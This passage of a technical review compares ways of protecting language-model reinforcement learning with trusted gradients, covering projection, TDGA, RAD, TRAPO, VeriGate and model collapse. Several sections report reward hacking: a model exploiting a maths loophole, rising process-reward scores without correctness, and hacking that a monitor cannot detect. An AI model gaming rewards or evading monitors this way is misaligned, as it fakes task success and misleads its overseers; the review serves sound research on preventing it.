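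Zhao and colleagues addressed this by using the process reward early in training and then removing it. Its weight stayed at 0.5 until update 20, fell to 0.0625 by update 25 and reached zero at update 30. This schedule gave the best overall score, with the largest gain on Fine Cut, the longest task. The result comes from one training seed. They also chose when to reduce the weight after looking at the curves from the fixed-weight run, so another task might need a different schedule.

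They did not try projection. It might have caught part of the problem, because when some attempts at a task finish and others run out of turns, the outcome reward lowers the probability of the unfinished ones. If the process reward raises that probability, the gradients conflict. But earlier in training, looking at more footage seems to help. With the outcome reward alone, the agent went from viewing 32 images per attempt to 84. The two gradients could then agree, and a gate that acts only on conflicts would let the process reward strengthen the habit until it became harmful. Reducing the process reward's weight doesn't depend on detecting a conflict, but it discards whatever the agent could still have learned from the judge.

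In the same study, Zhao and colleagues also trained a model by self-distillation alone, with no trusted reward gradient. The self-teacher saw another model's suggestion for each turn. The overall score fell from 0.284 to 0.044, and attempts shortened from about 42 turns to 12. The average gradient was 4.9 times as long as in the run with only the outcome reward. If the two gradients had those lengths in a combined run and were at right angles, the largest learning rate certain to lower the trusted loss would be about 1/25 of the largest for the reward alone.

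### Keeping only the trusted directions

The methods so far remove what opposes the trusted data and keep everything else. A stricter alternative keeps only what resembles training on trusted data. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call their version trusted-direction gradient alignment, or TDGA. It works as follows:

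1. Train the model for a small number of supervised steps on clean data and record the change in each weight matrix.
2. Split each change into components by singular value decomposition. Each component has an output direction, which says how it alters the layer's output, and a singular value, which measures its size.
3. Keep the K largest components. Give each a weight equal to its singular value divided by the sum of all K.
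4. During reinforcement learning, keep only the part of each gradient that lies along these output directions, multiplied by the weights. Discard the rest.

In the two-parameter example, clean training changes only x, so TDGA would block all movement in y. It would still allow x to move either way, so if training then used the self-generated loss alone, x would go to 2. One-sided projection would block movement in x that opposes the clean gradient, but it would allow movement in y. A developer could use both methods, but in this example the self-generated data would then contribute nothing.

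Deng and colleagues tested TDGA against reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. The true reward is the score on held-out problems with the loophole removed. They compared TDGA with ordinary reinforcement learning and two methods that favour smoother regions of the loss surface, gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

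| Method | Highest true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| TDGA, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| TDGA, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| TDGA, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The baselines lost the ability to solve problems without the loophole, while TDGA kept it. The differences between values of K are too small to interpret. With 1,498 held-out problems, each marked right or wrong, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013.

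TDGA seems only to have delayed the hacking when K was 5 or 10. Ordinary training reached a loophole reward of about 0.9 within 50 steps. With K = 1, the model did not reach that level in 400 steps, but Deng and colleagues report that the K = 5 and K = 10 versions stayed free of hacking only until about step 200. If their batch size counts answers, as is common for GRPO, each step used 256 problems and an epoch took about 95 steps. Two epochs would then end near step 190, just before the hacking began. The last column of the table may therefore make these two versions look more durable than they are.

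When K is greater than 1, the weights in step 3 also shorten the gradient. If K = 3 and the singular values are 5, 3 and 2, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so a gradient with entries (1, 1, 1) along the three directions becomes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and loses almost two thirds of its length. This can delay hacking simply by slowing all learning, although an optimizer such as AdamW would undo much of a uniform reduction. Shrinkage can't explain the version that resisted hacking longest, because it used K = 1, where the only weight is 1. But there is no comparison with random directions, so any severe restriction on the updates might have had a similar effect.

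Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary, and it covers one loophole in one model with 3 billion parameters. They also compared the main update direction at steps 20 and 80. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the two directions was about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with hacking. A developer could use a sudden change in direction as a warning, but only if it also appears with other loopholes and seldom appears in healthy runs.

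### Which pulls get through

Projection works best against a pull that repeatedly conflicts with the trusted gradient. In SafeGrad, Yi and colleagues found that when a quarter of the user's data was harmful, the user and safety gradients had a negative cosine throughout training. Projection raised the cosine to zero each time, and the model's safety stayed stable while that of models trained with other methods steadily declined. SafeGrad's safety loss also helped, because its gradient grows as the model drifts.

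Where the trusted gradient is weak or noisy, projection slows the pull without stopping it. Each step can raise the trusted loss by an amount that looks harmless, but the increases add up. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) guards against this by limiting the total decline in safety. It tracks how much the loss on each safety example has risen and gives the most weight to examples near or past a set threshold. The method projects the fine-tuning gradient only when it would raise the violation too quickly. With exact gradients, a model that starts within the limit stays there. Small batches can still push it over, so the paper suggests a safety margin.

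No gate or limit helps with a pull that can't be detected from the trusted data. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), models could hack the reward in some ways that a monitor could detect and others that it could not. Penalizing the detected cases, or filtering them out of the training data, reduced detectable hacking but left high rates of the undetectable kind. Projection has the same limitation, though it uses a gradient rather than a monitor. If a learned signal rewards two shortcuts and the trusted problems expose only one, projection can block that one and leave the other open, as y was in the example.

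## Can reweighting, filtering or a tuned mixture do as well?

Some of these methods have larger reported gains than projection, but nobody has compared them with projection under the same conditions. They catch different errors, so several could be used alongside projection. The simplest alternative is to keep the plain weighted sum and tune its mixing weight λ.

### The case for a tuned weighted sum

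Two papers argue that specialised multi-task methods such as PCGrad add little to a well-trained weighted sum. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compares these methods with an equally weighted sum of the losses, in networks trained on several image tasks at once and on sets of simulated robot tasks. The plain sum matched or beat the specialised methods when it was used with the regularization and stabilization techniques that are standard in single-task training. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods help partly because they act as regularizers, which would make them redundant in a run that already has enough regularization.

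In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models on translation and image tasks, using many different task weights to find the best available trade-offs between tasks. Specialised multi-task optimisation methods did not improve on those trade-offs. Xin and colleagues attribute some earlier reports of gains to poorly tuned baselines.

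In reply, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) prove in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that, for linear networks too small to fit all tasks at once, a weighted sum of the losses cannot reach every optimal trade-off. The trade-offs it misses tend to be the balanced ones. This gives little support for projection on trusted data, because the developer there wants the lowest trusted loss rather than a balance, and a weighted sum with a small enough λ gets close to that.

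But a small λ also slows learning from the second source. The earlier example with parameters x and y shows how far tuning can make up for this. Suppose the self-generated data gives the correct target for y, which is 3. The table gives the full loss, which counts the errors in both x and y, when training starts from (1.5, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Method | After 50 steps | After 500 steps |
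|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plain sum, best λ | 0.24 (λ ≈ 0.43) | 0.012 (λ ≈ 0.075) |
| One-sided projection, λ = 1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

With ten times as many steps, tuning removes nearly all of the difference. If the right value for y is 0, a search over λ would give λ = 0 and almost no loss, while projection at λ = 1 would end with a loss of about 4.5. The search is based on the finished model's performance, so it can exclude a source that does harm in directions the trusted gradient does not reflect. But it requires a verified test that depends on y and a separate training run for each value of λ.

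Few tests on language models address this objection. In *CORD*, nine of ten runs with projection beat the plain sum at the same weight, but Yu and colleagues compared them at only two weights. In most of Guo and colleagues' comparisons, pairing each synthetic batch with a real one helped more than projection, which suggests that a better baseline can supply much of the gain.

### Weighting each token by its effect on reward

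A single λ treats every token from a teacher alike, even though some of its advice may help and some may hurt. Reward-aligned distillation (RAD), the method that Chen and colleagues propose, gives each token its own weight. A stronger model serves as the teacher, and a smaller student learns from it on answers that the student wrote. One training iteration works as follows:

1. The student writes eight answers to each of 64 problems, and the teacher gives its probability for every token.
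2. Every token starts with the same weight, c. The student takes a trial optimizer step on the weighted distillation loss.
3. The trial student answers 64 other training problems, again eight times each. An automatic check scores the answers, and GRPO turns the scores into an estimate of the reward gradient.
4. The method works backwards through the trial step to find how a small increase in each token's weight would change the reward. This is the token's score.
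5. Each weight becomes c plus a multiple of the score, clipped to between c − 1 and c + 1.
6. The student returns to its parameters from before the trial step and takes the real step with the new weights.

In the main maths runs, c was 0, so the weights ranged from −1 to 1. A positive weight trains the student towards the teacher on that token, a negative weight trains it away from the teacher, and a weight of zero leaves the teacher out. At c = 0, the trial step contains no distillation gradient, but AdamW can still move the parameters through momentum and weight decay.

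RAD uses a Jacobian-vector product to measure how all the token losses change at once if the parameters move in a given direction, because computing a separate gradient for every token would be far too slow. That direction comes from the reward gradient, adjusted for how AdamW and gradient clipping change an update.

The maths runs used a 30-billion-parameter teacher and two students. The table shows average accuracy on six competition benchmarks and training time in hours. RAD trained for 100 updates and the other methods for 200, because RAD generates twice as many answers per update. ExOPD is a variant of distillation that exaggerates the teacher's preferences. RAD-Simple omits the trial step and computes its reward gradient from the answers already used for distillation.

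| Method | 1.7B student (%) | Hours | 4B student (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4 | – | 52.4 | – |
| GRPO | 24.5 | 5.1 | 57.3 | 14.8 |
| Plain distillation | 31.1 | 14.3 | 53.1 | 12.5 |
| ExOPD | 32.6 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 39.6 |
| RAD | 39.1 | 16.7 | 59.8 | 26.8 |
| RAD-Simple | 38.4 | 32.5 | 60.8 | 27.9 |

RAD beat the best baseline by 6.5 points with the smaller student and 2.5 with the larger one. The best baseline was ExOPD in one case and GRPO in the other. On programming problems, RAD gained 8.7 points with the smaller student and 6.4 with a student from another model family.

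RAD took about 17% longer than plain distillation for the smaller student and more than twice as long for the larger one. For the smaller student, it also took over three times as long as GRPO, and the trial step and the new answers it requires used 47% of the training time in that run. When Chen and colleagues matched the methods on training time instead, using four of the six benchmarks, RAD scored 32.8% and GRPO 27.0%. GRPO reached 33.3% after 450 updates, but at the pace of its first 290 updates, that would take about 19 hours, compared with 12 for RAD.

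These are single training runs, and the reported deviations measure only variation between sampled answers, so a gain of 2.5 points is less secure than one of 6.5. The ablations on the smaller student show much larger effects. After 100 updates, RAD scored 32.7% on the four benchmarks. Reversing every score reduced this to 0.4%. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each answer reduced it to 6.4%, so it matters which tokens get which weights. Without negative weights, accuracy was 25.0%.

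The evidence for the trial step is weaker. Using the reward gradient from before the step gave the smaller student 34.3% accuracy, slightly better than the full method, but gave the larger student 47.2%, compared with 55.3% for the full method. Calculating the scores as if the optimizer were plain gradient descent lowered the smaller student's accuracy to 16.9%. This suggests that AdamW's scaling matters, but if the multiplier in step 5 stayed the same, a change in the size of the scores could explain part of the drop.

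### One projection or a weight for every token

RAD's scores are closely related to the test for gradient conflict. With plain gradient descent and no trial step, a token's score is proportional to ⟨a, bₜ⟩, where bₜ is the distillation gradient from that token. One-sided projection instead sums the bₜ over all tokens, then takes one inner product with a.

Summing the token gradients before comparing them with the trusted gradient hides which tokens conflict with it. Suppose the trusted gradient is a = (2, 0) and two tokens have gradients (1, 1) and (−2, 1). Their sum is (−1, 2), as in the running example, and projection changes it to (0, 2). The tokens' separate inner products with a are 2 and −4. If RAD starts from c = 0 and multiplies these by 0.5, clipping gives weights of 1 and −1, and the weighted gradient is (3, 0). Subtracting it lowers the trusted loss at a rate of 6, while subtracting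 the projected gradient (0, 2) leaves that loss unchanged. Projection also adds a to the update, which lowers the loss at a rate of 4, whereas RAD uses the reward gradient only to set the weights.

The methods also treat unrelated learning differently. A third token with gradient (0, 5) is at right angles to a, so its score is zero. Projection would keep it in full, while RAD would ignore it at c = 0 and keep it at c = 1. A starting weight of c = 0 therefore reduces the influence of teacher errors that a trusted gradient cannot detect, but it also discards useful lessons that have no immediate effect on the reward. In a four-way comparison on the smaller student, c = 0 reached 32.7% and c = 1 reached 26.3%, though c = 1 learned faster at first.

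Starting from zero also guarantees that, to first order under plain gradient descent, no token contributes to an increase in the trusted loss, because each weight has the same sign as ⟨a, bₜ⟩. This guarantee fails at c = 1, where a mildly conflicting token can keep a positive weight. As with projection, the guarantee covers only the batch that supplied a, and noise in that batch can give a harmful token's weight the wrong sign.

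With AdamW, the raw gradients can fail to show a conflict. Before training, the update from uniform distillation had a cosine of +0.14 with the ordinary reward direction, but −0.14 with the direction adjusted for the optimizer. A conflict-only gate on the raw gradients would have left that update unchanged. RAD's weights raised the adjusted cosine to +0.45 and lowered the ordinary one to −0.07. Applying ordinary projection after RAD would then remove part of the update that RAD's weights were meant to produce, so a combination of the two should use the optimizer's scaling in both.

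### Choosing which unlabelled problems to train on

Both projection and RAD need a trusted gradient during the update. TRAPO uses trusted data earlier, to select which unlabelled problems enter the update. It rewards answers to those problems by majority vote.

In each epoch, TRAPO records every problem's pass rate, the share of answers that earn the reward. After a warm-up on labelled problems only, it compares each unlabelled problem's pass-rate history with the average history of the labelled ones. It keeps the unlabelled problems with the highest cosine similarity, plus any others above a fixed threshold, and then includes their histories in the average.

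Suppose the average history of the labelled problems over three passes is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). An unlabelled problem with the history (0.3, 0.5, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with that average. The similarity is 0.93 for a problem whose answers agreed from the start, at (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), and 0.73 for one whose agreement fell, at (0.8, 0.5, 0.3). The rule would favour the first unlabelled problem, on the theory that the model is learning it in the same way as problems with known answers.

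But a wrong answer that gains votes on every pass produces the same history, so the rule can exclude sudden or unstable agreement but not an error that reinforces itself at a typical pace.

Yang and colleagues tested TRAPO on a 7-billion-parameter maths model, with these average accuracies on six benchmarks:

| Labelled problems | Unlabelled problems | Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | GRPO | 39.4 |
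| 1,000 | 3,000 | Best simple mixture | 40.0 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | TRAPO | 42.6 |
| 4,000 | 0 | GRPO | 43.1 |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | TRAPO | 45.6 |
| 45,000 | 0 | GRPO | 45.5 |

With 1,000 labels, TRAPO came within half a point of a model that had labels for all 4,000 problems. With 4,000 labels, it matched a model trained on 45,000. According to the abstract, TRAPO beat the fully labelled model on every benchmark, but in the paper's own results it scored lower on two, AIME 2024 and AMC.

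A later test was less favourable to TRAPO. In *GeoMin*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran it on a different model and dataset, with labels for 10% of the problems. TRAPO scored 43.8%, compared with 43.2% for simply adding majority-vote rewards, and did slightly worse than that mixture on general reasoning. The two papers share several authors, who had little reason to want TRAPO to do badly, except that it was now the baseline for their new method.

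The rerun also shows why the gain was small. TRAPO found only 12.3% of the unlabelled problems whose majority answer was correct, and 81.8% of the problems it selected had a correct majority answer. GeoMin instead selects problems by comparing the model's internal activations on unlabelled answers with its activations on labelled answers known to be right or wrong. It found 88.5% of the problems whose majority answer was correct, 89.5% of its selections were correct, and accuracy rose to 47.9%.

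Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 unlabelled problems have a correct majority answer. At those rates, TRAPO would select about 740 of these and 160 problems with a wrong majority answer, while GeoMin would select about 5,310 and 620. GeoMin, the better method, would train on almost four times as many wrong labels as TRAPO. A strict filter can lose more by excluding good data than it gains by excluding bad data. This also fits Wilson and colleagues' argument that unrelated label errors tend to cancel.

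### Using the learned signal only where the verifier gives none

Filtering can also apply to the source of the reward instead of the problem. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, combine an answer check with a process reward model, which is a learned model that scores each step of a solution. The rule depends on the results for a group of eight answers:

- If some answers are right and others wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the process reward model.
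- If all are wrong, training uses the step scores.
- If all are right, neither signal rewards or penalizes anything.

In an all-wrong group, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. For step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the sums are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1. A promising step thus gets less credit if the later steps score poorly. VeriGate then subtracts the group's average sum from each sum and divides by the standard deviation of the sums.

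The fallback is used often. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one maths dataset and 82.9% in a harder one. After one pass of GRPO, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%, so the learned signal would control most of the updates on the harder set.

Unlike VeriGate, Self-Distilled Policy Gradient, described earlier, turns its self-teacher off when every answer to a problem is wrong. VeriGate learns something from those problems, but no trusted signal then contradicts the one it learns from.

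Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improves results by an average of about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion. These figures are averages of the relative gains on six benchmarks. The average score rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one. Small benchmarks strongly affect the averaged relative gains. On AIME, the larger model rose from 6.67% to 10%, a relative gain of 50% that amounts to one more solved problem out of 30. An improved version of GRPO averaged 26.6% with the smaller model, only 1.2 points below VeriGate.

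The gate seems to matter more than the detailed step scores. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the answer check with the product of a solution's step scores, the smaller model averaged 10.0%. This was reward hacking, as the process reward model's scores kept rising while correctness hardly changed. Adding the gate to this crude reward raised the average to 26.7%, close to the full method's average.

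VeriGate's update provably does not change if the process reward model shifts or rescales all of a group's summed scores by the same amounts. This removes one route to reward hacking, but not a bias towards long answers. If the reward model adds a fixed bonus to every step, the sums for earlier steps in longer solutions include more bonuses and so rise more than the others.

They also tested a fixed mixture on all problems, adding the check's result to every step score with a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Larger weights brought no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy. This counts against simple mixing, but they tried no weights above 1, so they did not test mixtures in which the check would dominate. Mixing rewards for each step is also different from adding two separately computed losses.

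### Keeping real data and checking synthetic data over many rounds

Errors can also build up from round to round when a model repeatedly generates data and trains on it, which researchers call model collapse. We can learn little about this process from a conflict test on one update, but theoretical work addresses how keeping real data or filtering synthetic data changes it.

Suppose a model estimates one number, and each batch of data adds an independent random error with variance v. If every round trains only on new data from the latest model, the errors add up, and the variance after ten rounds is 11v. If every round keeps all earlier data, including the original real batch, and adds one new batch, the error from round k has a weight of 1/(k + 1). The variance is then about 1.56v after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65v.

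Keeping old data works less well against errors that share a direction. If each generated batch is also too high by δ, the total shift after ten rounds is 10δ if each batch replaces the old data, and about 2δ and still growing slowly if the data accumulates. Including a fixed share of real data in every round limits the shift to δ if half the data is real, or 9δ if a tenth is. In its review of earlier work, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also lists accumulating data and mixing in real data as ways to stabilize retraining, and cites a finding that performance degrades progressively without enough fresh real data.

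They study whether checking synthetic data can replace fresh real data. In their linear model, the verifier has an imperfect estimate of the correct parameters. It accepts a synthetic example if the output is close enough to what that estimate predicts, and each new round trains only on accepted examples. This can reduce random error at first, but repeated rounds bring the model to the verifier's estimate. With a stricter verifier, the model reaches the same estimate at a different speed.

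Suppose the correct value is 3 and the verifier's centre is 2.5. A model that starts at 1 improves until it reaches 2.5 and then stops. One that starts at 2.9 also moves to 2.5, so its error grows from 0.1 to 0.5. Verification prevents collapse in both cases, but the model ends up only as accurate as the verifier.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 real pictures of handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The digits became clearer and more realistic with filtering, but deteriorated and lost variety without it. Summarization experiments with a 135-million-parameter language model were also consistent with the theory.

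For language models, the result favours exact checks over learned judges, because an exact check of the final answer has no learned bias. But such a check doesn't cover the reasoning, so many rounds of training on accepted answers could make faulty reasoning more common.

### What each approach needs and can catch

The table compares the approaches with one-sided projection.

| Approach | What it needs | What it can catch | Use with projection |
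|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided projection | A trusted gradient at every step | Updates that oppose the current trusted batch | – |
| Tuned λ | Several training runs and a broad verified test | A source that makes the finished model worse | Tune λ with projection switched on |
| RAD | A teacher's token probabilities and rewards on new answers | Tokens whose distillation would lower the reward | Project the weighted gradient, allowing for the optimizer |
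| TRAPO | Labelled problems and several passes over the data | Problems whose vote shares develop unusually | Filter, then project what remains |
| VeriGate | An answer check and a process reward model | Step scores that would override a mixed result from the check | Protect the gradient from groups with mixed results |
| Verified synthetic data | A check on every example | Examples that fail the check | Filter, then project what remains |
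| Retained real data | A store of real examples | No single error, but it limits how errors build up | Use the real data for the protected gradient |

Combining projection with VeriGate is attractive because a mini-batch usually contains several problems. Groups with mixed results supply a trusted gradient, while all-wrong groups supply one based on learned step scores. Projection could stop the step scores on hard problems from undoing what the model has just learned on easier ones. VeriGate's gate does not prevent this because it works on each problem separately.

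None of the papers on RAD, TRAPO, GeoMin or VeriGate includes a projection baseline. Chen and colleagues also do not compare RAD with a fixed weighted sum of the GRPO and distillation losses, so their maths results do not show how much of the gain comes from weighting tokens and how much from using both signals. A projection baseline for TRAPO would train on every unlabelled problem and remove only the part of the gradient that conflicts with the gradient from labelled problems. Comparing this baseline with TRAPO could show whether it is better to exclude doubtful problems or to keep them and project their gradient.

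A fair comparison would also give each method the same total computing budget, including tuning. Yu and colleagues estimate that projection makes a training iteration about 1.2 times as long, so a search over five values of λ takes about as long as four runs with projection. The comparison would also need several seeds for each method and a verified test not used to choose that method's settings. It would then show whether projection saves a developer the search over λ or only adds another setting to tune.
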